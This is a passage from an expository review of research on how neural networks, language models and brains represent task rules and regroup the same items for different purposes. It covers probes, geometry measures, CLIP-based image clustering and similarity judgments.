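*u* = max(0, *x* + 2*c*) and *v* = max(0, *y* − 2*c*),

and the network answers yes if *u* + *v* is greater than 2. Under the horizontal rule, *v* is always 0 and *u* is *x* + 2, so the answer is yes whenever *x* is positive. Under the vertical rule, *u* is always 0 and the answer depends only on *y*. A blob at (0.5, −0.5) therefore gets a yes under the horizontal rule and a no under the vertical one.

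Flesch and colleagues found much the same arrangement in their trained networks. Up to about 60% of the hidden units in the rich networks responded under only one of the rules. Removing these units reduced accuracy to about 70%, while removing the units that responded under both rules did not reduce accuracy.

Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks handled noisy images better. Rich networks also needed only three of the six main dimensions of their hidden activity for full accuracy, whereas lazy networks needed eight of nine.

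The rich solution has a disadvantage if the goal changes again. In the two-unit example, the hidden layer does not pass on *y* under the horizontal rule, so no new readout could tell whether *x* + *y* is positive. A lazy network keeps both positions under both rules, so a new readout could use either. Flesch and colleagues leave open which kind of network generalises better.

In the rich networks, removing the units for one rule damaged performance only under that rule. The separate-functions hypothesis predicts this result, but these networks were too shallow to test it well. They had only one hidden layer, which left almost no room to compute a shared state before the separate computations for each rule.

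Flesch and colleagues scanned people's brains during the final test and found that activity in prefrontal and parietal areas best fitted the arrangement with perpendicular axes. Activity in early visual areas mostly reflected the number of branches, whichever garden the tree was for. Early visual areas therefore seem to describe the tree the same way across tasks, and later areas seem to select what the current task needs. People whose activity fitted the perpendicular arrangement better were also less influenced by the irrelevant feature in their choices, though the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.38). The neurons of one of Mante's monkeys fitted the same arrangement, but the other monkey's neurons mostly tracked one of the two features.

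A follow-up, *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained networks with two hidden layers on pictures of trees, alternating between the two rules. The first hidden layer gave each rule its own axis, and the second aligned the axes so that the same direction could represent the same answer under both rules. When an ordinary network learned one rule and then the other, it applied the second rule to both tasks.

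### How to measure abstract geometry

In these experiments an extra signal indicates the rule, but often a person or network has to infer the rule from what happens and then apply it to items it has not seen under that rule. This is easier with an abstract geometry, in which the rule shifts every item's representation in the same direction. Neuroscientists measure this geometry in two ways.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear probe on conditions that were not in its training data. For example, researchers might train a probe to tell rule 1 from rule 2 using only the representations of one word, then test it on another word. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

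The parallelism score, or PS, compares directions. Let **a** be the change in one word's representation when the rule switches from 1 to 2, and **b** the change in another's. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

PS = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The cosine similarity between two words' changes is 1 if the changes point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With more than two words, researchers average it over the pairs.

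Here are two possible sets of representations for the nonsense words "baf" and "teq". They differ only in the last point.

| | Parallelogram | Not a parallelogram |
|---|---|---|
| baf, rule 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| baf, rule 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| teq, rule 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| teq, rule 2 | (3, 5) | (7, 1) |
| Accuracy of a probe trained on all four points | 1 | 1 |
| CCGP | 1 | 0.5 |
| PS | 1 | 0 |

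In the parallelogram, the switch adds (0, 4) to both words, so PS is 1. A probe trained on baf outputs "rule 2" when the second coordinate is above 2. This works for teq too, because its second coordinate is 1 under rule 1 and 5 under rule 2. A probe trained on teq also works for baf.

In the other arrangement, the switch adds (0, 4) to baf but (4, 0) to teq. These changes are perpendicular, so PS is 0. The probe trained on baf classifies both of teq's points as rule 1, so it is right half the time. Training on teq and testing on baf gives the same score. But a probe trained on all four points separates the rules perfectly, because the first coordinate plus twice the second is at most 5 under rule 1 and at least 8 under rule 2.

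An ordinary probe therefore can't tell a network that represents the rule itself from one that represents "baf under rule 2" and "teq under rule 2" as unrelated facts, but CCGP and PS can. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the rule.

### Why practice on many tasks helps

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how such geometry could arise. They described each stimulus by five variables, such as a berry's colour and shape, and scrambled these into an input with nearly 200 dimensions. They then trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about each stimulus at once. For each question, a randomly placed flat boundary through the space of possible stimuli separated the yes answers from the no answers.

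A linear probe was trained on a new question using stimuli from one half of the space, then tested on the other half. It was more than 90% accurate once the network had trained on eight questions. When each question applied only to part of the space, the network needed 14 questions to reach that accuracy. A network trained on ten questions could also learn a new one from a few examples almost as well as a learner that received the five variables directly.

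In a network with only one question, by contrast, the representation collapsed onto a single line running from no to yes, which left little information for answering anything else. With many questions, a single line is not enough. The correct answers all depend on the same five variables, so a five-dimensional representation of those variables is an efficient way to produce them all.

The questions have to be related, though. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid and randomly labeled each cell yes or no, so that the questions had almost nothing in common. Training on these grid questions alone did not produce an abstract geometry for the original variables. But a network trained on 15 of the ordinary questions kept a strongly abstract geometry even when it also learned 45 grid questions.

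These results agree with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that many simple tasks favour a shared state. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also reports shared representations in recurrent networks trained on several tasks. But a network can perform well without neatly organised activity. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, mice developed separate patterns of brain activity for the same sight in different hidden situations. Transformers and most of the recurrent networks in the study predicted the next sight accurately without separating the situations nearly as much. A network's output depends on only some directions in its activity, so the rest can remain tangled.

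### Hidden rules in the human brain

Researchers reported at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) that monkeys' brains have an abstract geometry when the correct responses in a task repeatedly reverse. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, looked for this geometry in people. They recorded neurons in patients with electrodes in six brain regions. The patients learned which response each stimulus required, and from time to time the correct responses reversed without warning.

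Some patients learned to infer from a single error that every correct response had changed. Afterward, neurons in their hippocampus, a region important for memory, represented the hidden rule in an abstract format. The geometry of this representation was similar whether patients had worked out the structure by trial and error or from verbal instructions. Among the recorded regions, only the hippocampus represented several features of the task in this way.

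*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures under different questions. Largely separate neurons responded to the pictures and to the questions, and only 50 responded to particular combinations of the two. This broadly resembles how ISC represents items and tasks in separate layers. But both studies only recorded activity, so they can't show that the patients' answers depended on it.

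### Four nonsense words

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the reversal task into text. Each session uses four nonsense words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". A person or a language model sees one word at a time and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing.

Two hidden rules determine the answers, and every word has opposite answers under the two rules. If the answer to baf is left under one rule, it is right under the other. The rule switches without warning every 15 to 32 trials.

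Suppose the answer to baf changes from left to right. Someone who understands that all four answers switch together can reverse them after the first error, while someone who has memorised them separately must relearn each word and will also get teq wrong the next time it appears. Zeng and Wang looked at the first new word after that error. They classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials, over all the switches in the session, was significantly above chance.

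The researchers tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also tested four proprietary models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After exclusions, they had 328 sessions from open-weight models, 27 from proprietary models and 41 from people.

In the sessions that showed inference, accuracy dropped to almost zero at the switch because the switch was unannounced. On the next trial, it rose above 90% for people and to about 80% for models. People showed inference significantly more often than models, and proprietary models generally showed it more often than open ones, which showed it in 53 sessions (16.2%). Larger open models showed it more often, with a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithm of a model's size and its rate of inference.

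Zeng and Wang selected the sessions for quick recovery, so the recovery is less informative than it seems. To pass their test, a model must get at least 77% to 90% of a session's relevant trials right, depending on whether the session has nine switches or as many as 15. The models' 80% is therefore close to the minimum for selection. Across all the open models' sessions, average accuracy on these trials was only 45%.

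The comparison with people also favours people. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 human sessions because overall accuracy was below 80%. Someone who relearns each word separately makes about four errors after every switch, which limits their accuracy to about 83%, and a few other mistakes would put them below the cutoff. The cutoff therefore probably removed many people who did not infer the rule. Models only had to be reliably better than chance just before each switch, which is a much easier requirement.

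The open models also received different feedback from people. Their prompts always showed the correct response to each earlier trial, whatever the model had answered. After a switch, a model therefore saw an example of the new rule, while a person saw only that their own answer had earned nothing. The open models also had to choose "left" or "right" without first reasoning in writing. The four proprietary models had 27 sessions in total, about seven each, so a single session can change a model's rate by about 15 percentage points. These four are also well behind current models, so their results are weak evidence of how often today's models would infer the rule.

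A more basic limitation is that the reversal task doesn't test whether a network can form new groups. If baf and teq go left under one rule while zir and dru go right, the reversal sends baf and teq right and zir and dru left. The two groups stay the same and only their labels change. By contrast, a leafy tree with few branches belongs with different trees in each of the two gardens. The reversal task does test whether a network can detect a change of rule and apply it to every item, which re-sorting also requires.

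### The geometry of the hidden rule

Zeng and Wang measured the open models' activity just before each answer, using only trials the model got right. To calculate CCGP, they trained a probe to tell the rules apart on two of the words and tested it on the other two.

| | All layers, no inference | All layers, inference | Higher layers, no inference | Higher layers, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
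| Ordinary probe | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| CCGP | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| PS | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The rule had a more abstract geometry in sessions that showed inference, most clearly in the higher layers, which are closer to the output. A probe could identify the word about 99% of the time in both kinds of session, and the lower layers already represented it well. The models therefore seem to represent the word from the lower layers onward and the rule more clearly in the higher ones.

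However, the scores were also well above chance in the sessions without inference. In another analysis, a probe identified the rule about 90% of the time before the next word appeared, whether or not the session showed inference. By that point, the prompt contains a record of recent answers, which reveals the rule. This suggests that models that failed to infer the rule often still encoded it.

That could mean the information was inert, but it could also be because most trials come well after a switch, when the model has seen several examples under the new rule. By then, a model might represent the rule well even if it had failed to update it after one error. A better test would measure the geometry on the first few trials after each switch. Zeng and Wang did find that the geometry was weaker on trials where a model made an error, which suggests that it matters for individual answers.

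The differences between successful and unsuccessful sessions in the table may also partly reflect model size, because larger models showed inference much more often and so probably contributed most of the successful sessions. Zeng and Wang shuffled the labels across all sessions, not just among sessions from the same model, so their significance tests don't rule this out. However, most of their measures of geometry did not increase significantly with model size, though 11 models are too few to exclude a moderate effect.

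### What happens when training changes the geometry

Two interventions provide stronger evidence because they compare versions of the same models. In one, Zeng and Wang fine-tuned the open models to predict the responses and outcomes in new sessions with different nonsense words. The share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first new word after an error rose from 45% to 77%. The rule's geometry also became more abstract, with CCGP rising from 0.59 to 0.67 and PS from 0.48 to 0.64 in the analysis for this comparison.

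This shows that models can learn the task and that the geometry changes along with performance, but not that the geometry causes the improvement, since fine-tuning could have changed many other things.

The other intervention trained the geometry directly. Zeng and Wang sorted the models' representations by rule, correct response and reward, then adjusted the weights so that changing any one of these would move the representation in the same direction, whatever the other two were. For the rule, this pushes the representations towards a parallelogram like the one in the example. Although the models were not trained to predict any answers, the share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, 2.7 times the original rate, and accuracy on the first new word after an error rose to 63%.

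Applying the method only to the lower layers raised accuracy by about five percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the method was applied only to the middle layers and by 21 when it was applied only to the higher layers. This suggests that the improvement came from organising information in the layers that represent the rule best, and not simply from additional training.

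But the method also gave the models information about the correct answers, because it used the true hidden rule and the correct response to choose which representations to compare. Training a model to represent "left" and "right" consistently just before it answers is close to teaching it the answers. To separate this effect from the effect of the geometry, one could train models with the same labels but without making the directions parallel.

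A more direct test would leave the weights unchanged and add a direction to the model's activity in the middle of a session. If the model stores the rule as that single direction, its answers to all four words should reverse at once. If the answer to baf reversed but the answer to teq did not, the model would be relying on separate facts about each word. A model might also succeed without a lasting representation of the rule, by finding the last point in the prompt where baf had its new answer and copying the answers to the other words from there.

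### New groups of the same sentences

In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same sentences with labels that grouped them in different ways, and tested whether the models could learn each grouping from examples in the prompt.

The researchers derived the labels from the models' own representations. They recorded a model's activity for each sentence, chose a direction in that activity, and labelled sentences on one side of the midpoint 1 and those on the other side 0. The directions were principal components, which are ordered by how much the representations vary along them. If the representations differed most by how emotional the sentences were, for example, the first component would run from calm to emotional. Most components don't match any familiar category, so a model can't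 do well just by recognising a standard task such as separating moral from immoral acts. Because each label was defined by a direction in one layer, a linear probe could read it from that layer.

Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters received sequences of 500 sentences about everyday morality. They learned to predict labels based on the first, second, fourth and eighth components of their representations fairly well, and improved with more examples. They learned much less about labels based on the 32nd, 128th and 512th components, even after hundreds of examples. The models could therefore re-sort the same sentences in several ways, but mainly along directions already prominent in their representations.

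When a model learned a way of sorting, sentences with the same label moved closer together in its final layer during the prompt, and the two groups became easier to separate. Accuracy correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how easily a flat boundary could separate the groups, and at −0.87 with the number of dimensions over which each group was spread. The correlations were weaker, at 0.52 and −0.58, when the researchers tested one model on five sets of sentences. These correlations don't establish whether the change in geometry produced the right answers or only accompanied them. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, also identify separability as one of two geometric factors that govern classification from examples, along with alignment.

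Xiong and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning methods that used the same final-layer representations. The answers most closely matched those of a prototype learner, which averages the examples with each label and assigns a new sentence to the label with the closer average. Other methods, which adjust a boundary after each example, could get more answers right from the same representations, so the models were not using all the useful information in them.

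The failures on minor components are weaker evidence against flexible sorting than they may seem. The 512th component captures very little of the difference between sentences and may be mostly noise, whereas "worth saving from a fire" depends on properties that matter for many other purposes. A fairer test of everyday re-sorting would use goals that make sense to people but don't line up with the model's most prominent directions. Sorting by real goals may also require a more complicated boundary than a flat one.

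How a model reorganises its activity may also depend on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that representations followed straighter paths as models processed natural language and structured grid tasks, but not consistently when models learned from a few examples or answered questions. Xiong and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. They suggest that writing out intermediate steps might give a model more chance to separate the groups before it answers.

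## Can vision networks regroup the same images for a new purpose?

The language models in Xiong and colleagues' experiment re-sorted sentences mainly along directions that were already prominent. Vision networks have a similar limitation. Given a photograph of a cat in a living room, a typical network produces an embedding that mostly describes the cat, which is little use to someone looking for pictures of remote controls. To address this, researchers have tried reading the same embedding differently for each purpose and changing how the network processes the image.

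### What a classifier has no reason to keep

Suppose a network learns from photographs labelled only "dog" or "cat". Training lowers the loss, −log *P*(correct label | photograph), which depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label. A dog on a beach and a dog in a kitchen share a label, so the network can represent them identically without raising this loss. Johnston and Fusi's small networks lost information in this way when they were trained on only one task.

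Real classifiers keep more than this argument suggests, partly because training doesn't reward them for deleting information either. The edges and textures that identify a dog also describe sofas and sand, and the setting can be a clue to the label. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, note that features from image-recognition networks were a better guide to similarity than hand-designed measures. But a measure built on these features gives the same answer regardless of the respect in which the images are being compared. In their tests, people saw three images and picked the odd one out in a given respect, such as colour or pose. LPIPS, one such measure, agreed with a randomly chosen person 46.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

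DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels, also favours whatever is most prominent, so a fixed set of labels is not the only cause. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) added one of five objects, such as a fruit bowl, to photographs of kitchens and other scenes. They then searched for another photograph of the same kind of scene with the same object. DINOv2's closest match contained the object 44% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its embeddings therefore held some information about the added object, but the scene dominated.

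### Early work on conditional similarity

Computer vision researchers have long tried to make similarity depend on a condition. *CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Conditional Similarity Networks, a 2017 design that gives each condition a mask over the embedding. The mask selects the dimensions that count, much like the attention weights in psychologists' models of similarity. The network could handle only a fixed list of conditions. GeneCIS, a 2023 benchmark, replaced the list with free text, such as a request to focus on one attribute of an image.

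Research on human vision shows that a verbal cue can direct a person's attention and change how they parse a scene. A network could likewise use the goal while it processes the image, not only when it compares the finished embeddings.

### How CLIP matches images to words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. It learned from a large collection of images with captions. Training pulled each image's embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image *x*, a user writes a list of possible labels *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and CLIP computes

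*P*(*t*<sub>*k*</sub> | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*t*<sub>*k*</sub>) / τ) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*t*<sub>*j*</sub>) / τ).

Here *f* is the image encoder, *g* is the text encoder, every embedding has length 1, and τ determines how strongly CLIP favours the best match.

For example, suppose a photograph's embedding is (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1), and the texts "drinking", "reading", "garden" and "office" point along the four axes in that order. If the labels are actions, "drinking" scores 0.7 and "reading" scores 0.1. If the labels are places, "garden" scores 0.7 and "office" scores 0.1, with the same photograph embedding. In the shared-state hypothesis, *f*(*x*) is the state and the list of labels is part of the readout.

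This requires no new training, but the user has to know the names of the groups. The text also doesn't affect how similar two images are to each other. Adding its embedding *t* to the image embeddings *a* and *b* leaves the difference between them unchanged, because (*a* + *t*) − (*b* + *t*) = *a* − *b*. When Ruthardt and colleagues tried this in their search for objects, it improved the results by only 0.02%.

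### Sorting photographs by action, place or mood

*Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduced OAK, a system that learns a new grouping from a few examples. The researchers tested it on the Stanford photographs of people, which annotators had sorted into 40 actions, 10 places and 4 moods. The action set had about 10,000 photographs and the place and mood sets had about 1,000 each, with some photographs in more than one set.

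For each way of sorting, called a context, OAK receives the names of half the classes and 16 labelled photographs of each. It must then sort the unlabelled photographs into these known classes and the novel ones. OAK receives the number of novel classes but not their names. For mood, the known classes are "adventurous" and "joyful", and the novel ones are "focused" and "relaxed".

It works as follows:

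1. CLIP's image encoder divides a photograph into patches and passes information among them. OAK adds extra vectors, called context tokens, to the patches. Training changes only these tokens, and CLIP's own weights stay frozen.
2. A clustering objective pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same photograph, and those of labelled photographs in the same class.
3. A chatbot reads the names of the known classes and suggests others that might belong with them.
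4. At the start of each pass through the data, OAK sorts the photographs into clusters and matches the clusters to candidate names by comparing image and text embeddings. Training then moves the photographs towards their cluster's name.
5. After training, OAK clusters the photographs once more to get its final answer.

The encoder now computes *f*([*x*, *z*<sub>*c*</sub>]), where *z*<sub>*c*</sub> stands for the tokens for context *c*, so the same photograph has a different embedding in each context. Maps of the network's attention highlighted hands for action, faces for mood and backgrounds for place. OAK once misclassified a photograph of a focused person holding a relaxed cat as "relaxed" after attending to the cat.

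Wang, Mo and colleagues compared OAK with CLIP using either the chatbot's guesses or the true names for the novel classes. They also tried clustering CLIP's ordinary embeddings, and generalized category discovery (GCD), which fine-tunes CLIP with the clustering objective but no text. The table gives the percentage of photographs each method sorted correctly. The last three rows come from the supplement to *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* and are averages over five choices of labelled photographs.

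| Method | Action: known | Action: novel | Place: known | Place: novel | Mood: known | Mood: novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, guessed names | 93.5 | 38.6 | 58.3 | 34.2 | 75.9 | 35.4 |
| CLIP, true names | 93.6 | 80.3 | 59.6 | 59.7 | 78.8 | 65.8 |
| Clustering CLIP's embeddings | 63.0 | 57.8 | 62.8 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 78.3 |
| GCD | 87.8 | 62.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 46.2 | 46.1 |
| OAK | 89.8 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 59.6 | 77.4 |

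OAK's advantage is clearest for novel actions, where it nearly matched CLIP given the true names. For novel places, it beat GCD by only two points. The result for mood is less certain. The paper's headline figure for novel moods is 87.4%, but the average over five choices was 77.4%, with a standard deviation of 12.7, and plain clustering did just as well. OAK still scored higher on moods overall, with 68.6% to plain clustering's 52.9%, because plain clustering did badly on known moods.

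The researchers also counted how often each method got all three contexts right for the same photograph. In the main experiment, OAK did this for 70.3% of 128 photographs and GCD for 52.3%. Averaged over the five choices, OAK scored 49.7% and GCD 45.3%, with standard deviations of 15 and 10, so it is unclear whether OAK is better at this.

To see what each part contributes, Wang, Mo and colleagues removed the tokens, the text guidance or both. These are the overall accuracies from the main experiment:

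| Version | Action | Place | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (GCD) | 78.3 | 77.8 | 52.1 |
| Context tokens only | 78.1 | 67.5 | 48.3 |
| Text guidance only | 79.0 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Both | 86.9 | 85.9 | 78.4 |

Neither the names nor the tokens helped much alone, and the tokens alone made the results for places worse. A likely reason is that clustering groups similar photographs without specifying which kind of similarity matters. The names help specify it, and the tokens let the encoder use that information.

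### Was the information already in the embedding?

A computer-generated dataset called Clevr-4 allows a cleaner comparison. It contains about 8,400 pictures of simple objects, and every picture has a label for texture, colour, shape and number of objects. There are ten classes of each, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. These are overall accuracies, again averaged over five choices of labelled pictures except for CLIP with true names:

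| Method | Texture | Colour | Shape | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering CLIP's embeddings | 13.3 | 11.7 | 79.0 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, true names | 20.0 | 71.2 | 62.3 | 23.1 |
| GCD | 42.1 | 70.5 | 98.5 | 38.2 |
| OAK | 62.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 42.1 |

Clustering CLIP's embeddings recovered shape but almost nothing about colour. Yet when given the colour names, CLIP sorted the same embeddings by colour with 71.2% accuracy. The embeddings contained information about colour, but differences in shape outweighed it.

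CLAY, a method from Lim and colleagues, confirms this without any training. To sort by colour, a chatbot writes a list of colours and CLIP turns them into text embeddings. CLAY finds the 50 main directions along which these embeddings vary, then compares images only along those directions. This raised the score for finding pictures of the same colour from 19.9 to 67.9, on a scale where chance is about 10 and a perfect ranking scores 100. For texture the score rose only from 18.1 to 22.2, and for count from 13.9 to 21.8.

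Colour therefore fits the shared-state hypothesis well, with one embedding and a simple readout for each purpose. Texture and count fit it less well, because OAK did much better on them by changing how the encoder processed the picture. The contexts then share the encoder's frozen weights but not the same embedding of the picture. A trained probe might still extract more information about texture and count from the ordinary embedding than names or CLAY's directions do.

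OAK needs a separate training run for every context, and the researchers chose separate settings for each run. The results show that CLIP's stored features contain enough information to re-sort the images, but not that CLIP can re-sort them by itself when the purpose changes. Wang, Mo and colleagues introduce the problem with Barsalou's example of things to sell at a garage sale, but they tested fairly conventional groups, such as people playing the guitar, which have ordinary names and whose members often look alike.

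### Regrouping from a written instruction

Later systems avoid training for each context. Ruthardt and colleagues added layers to a frozen DINOv2 that let a written prompt influence how the network processes image patches. They trained these layers once, to mark the part of an image that a phrase describes. On a search for fruit bowls and other added objects, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 96.0%. It fell by 48 points when the prompt named a random wrong object, so the prompt was influencing the network's output. But picking out a named object is close to what the layers were trained to do, and easier than grouping people by mood.

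Zhong, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent*, used a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, without training it. The model described the relevant feature of each image, and a standard algorithm clustered the descriptions. On a scale from 0 for unrelated groups to 100 for perfect ones, playing cards scored 91.1 when sorted by number and 89.0 by suit. With a different embedding model that took in the image as well as the description, the score for suits fell to 30.6. In an example that used only images, the cards were grouped mostly by number even though the instruction asked for suits.

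The descriptions work because they leave out whatever is irrelevant, so the model has to describe every image again for each new purpose. In *ESMC*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead cluster the model's hidden states for text tokens, which they found to be strongly related to the corresponding image features.

Asking a model to do the whole job in one step worked less well in 2025. Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 10 to 30 of the Stanford photographs from two classes and told it how to group them. It correctly grouped 81% of the photographs by action, 69% by mood and 68% by place. A standard clustering algorithm given no instruction scored 80%, 71% and 78%. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its scores are mainly of historical interest.

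In the same study, a small model fine-tuned only to group images by object did better on all three Stanford contexts than one of the same design trained to follow instructions about colour, shape and so on. The test's design may explain this, because each set has only two classes and the most obvious difference between the photographs may often be the right one. Instructions mattered more on another set of images, where the object-trained model scored 65% when sorting by pattern and the instruction-trained model scored 93%.

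The odd-one-out test of Wang, Nitzan and colleagues is harder to pass this way, because the same three images come with several different questions. People agreed with each other 67.5% of the time. The best existing model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 58.4% of the time, and a model they fine-tuned on human answers reached 64.7%. A model could score higher than the rate of human agreement. If four in five people choose one image and the rest choose another, two random answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with 80% of people. However, Gemini had to rate two images at a time, while people saw all three.

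Even the fine-tuned model's ratings were partly affected by features irrelevant to the question. When asked to compare only the number of objects, the model rated a pair of ducks as more similar to another pair of ducks than to a pair of something else.

### Finding the rule that separates two sets

In all these tests, someone names the property that matters or labels some examples by class. In a Bongard problem, the solver sees six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't, and has to find the property and state the rule. These puzzles come from a 1970 book by Mikhail Bongard. A small outlined triangle could follow the rule because it is small, outlined or a triangle, depending on the other pictures.

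Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) used 99 of the original Bongard problems in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*. The average person solves about 47 of them, and the five best people in an earlier study averaged 63. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 44, and 51 when the researchers had it propose several rules and check them, partly by writing programs that measured the pictures. One such program calculated how close a shape was to a circle, and an algorithm then found the best cutoff between "elongated" and "compact".

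These puzzles have been in print for decades, so a model may have memorized some answers. Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides of each problem and found almost no change in accuracy. But in that test the model was given the rule and only had to classify pictures, so the result doesn't show whether it had memorized the rules.

Newly generated problems reduce this worry. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated more than 100,000 problems from rules such as "there are more outlined than filled objects". OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol picked the right rule from a list 68.8% of the time, but stated it without a list only 21.3% of the time. On a second set, where every rule combined two conditions, it picked the right rule 84.1% of the time and stated it 5.3%. With a list, a model can check each option against the pictures without having to think of the rule itself.

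A small language model graded the stated rules, and its grades matched people's 94% of the time. The 6% error rate is large compared with a score of 5.3%, but far too small to explain the gap between 5.3% and 84.1%. GPT-6-Sol could also use the combined rules when given them in words. It wrote programs that drew new scenes, and 83.4% of the scenes were correct.

Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in a much smaller model they had trained on both tasks. Given the correct rule, it drew 79.4% of scenes correctly on the first kind of problem and 50.1% on the second. When it had to work from its own statement of the rule, the figures fell to 38.7% and 21.2%. Both models had more trouble finding the relevant distinction than applying it.

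## Do language models sort things to suit the task, and do they stay consistent?

Researchers can test language models more directly than vision networks, because they can ask models and people the same questions in almost the same words. A model's answers can change from one test to the next because it sorts things to suit the task, which is a good sign, or because it is inconsistent.

If someone asks a model what to save from the burning house and then what to put in the garage sale, the answers should differ because the goal has changed. But if the goal is to rank the objects by value, asking for the price of each object should produce the same order as asking which object in each pair is worth more. If the orders differ, the model is guessing or using different information each time. On the shared-state hypothesis, a new goal changes the readout, but the underlying state stays the same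 however someone phrases the question.

The two kinds of change can be hard to separate when a question leaves the goal open. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared people's and language models' judgements of which words are similar. People sometimes matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", which go together. Models more often matched "cat" with "rat" and "dryer" with "dishwasher", which are the same type of thing. Neither answer is wrong if the question doesn't specify the kind of similarity. The study gives only a few such examples and draws no firm conclusion from them.

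### The same objects by size or by kind

Giallanza and Campbell found that language models' answers shifted with the task and the surrounding items more than text embeddings did. They advise cognitive scientists not to treat the two as equally sensitive to context.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, reused the 46 round objects that people had judged either by size or by kind. They asked three open-weight models with 9 to 27 billion parameters which of two named objects was more similar to a third. One version of the prompt said to judge by size, one said to judge by kind, and one left the property open. The researchers turned 2,500 answers per version into a map with similar objects close together, then measured its correlation with the maps they had from people, where 1 would be a perfect match.

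| Instruction to the model | People's map | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 2, 27B | Qwen 2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | kind | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| None | size | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Judge by kind | kind | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Judge by size | size | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Without an instruction, the models sorted mostly by kind. Telling them to judge by size brought only the largest model closer to people's size map, and it moved Qwen further away. Yet written instructions produced the most accurate answers of all the methods in the study, and with the best methods the models answered about as accurately as people.

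A model might answer well and still match people's map badly because people who judged size did not ignore kind completely. Their map also kept plants and manufactured things partly apart, so a model that judged by size alone would get the questions right but miss that part of the map. Studdiford and colleagues instead attribute the mismatch to a difference in how people and models control what they know. They asked each question with the options in only one order, so a preference for the first or second option could also have affected the maps.

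They also tried to change the goal by editing the network's internal activity while keeping the prompt neutral. In one method, they copied activity from a prompt containing solved examples into a prompt without any. In another, they took the average difference in activity between two sets of examples and added it to the network's activity. In a third, they adjusted features that a separate network had learned to pick out. All three methods gave less accurate answers than a plain instruction. When the goal was to sort by kind, the resulting maps matched people's at 0.26 to 0.66, compared with 0.76 to 0.82 for the instruction. The models can evidently change how they sort, but the researchers did not find what inside them makes the change. As in the Othello experiments, a failed edit may only mean that the researchers edited the wrong thing.

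### Something a clown carries

Ad hoc categories should be harder to sort by than size or kind, because their members often share nothing except their relevance to a situation. In *Getting Situated*, Edinger and Goldstone (2022) took 91 such categories from questions on *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. For example, balloons, pies, flowers, balls and horns are things a clown carries, and teeth, toys, money, homework and gloves are things children often lose. The researchers left out questions whose answers mostly belonged to one ordinary category, such as food. For comparison, they used 56 common categories, such as precious stones.

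The researchers tested three versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. They compared these with static embeddings from two older methods, word2vec and GloVe. A static embedding represents a word with the same list of numbers wherever it appears, whereas BERT's representation depends on the sentence. Each model produced up to 200 answers per question, and the researchers counted how many of the seven most popular human answers were among them.

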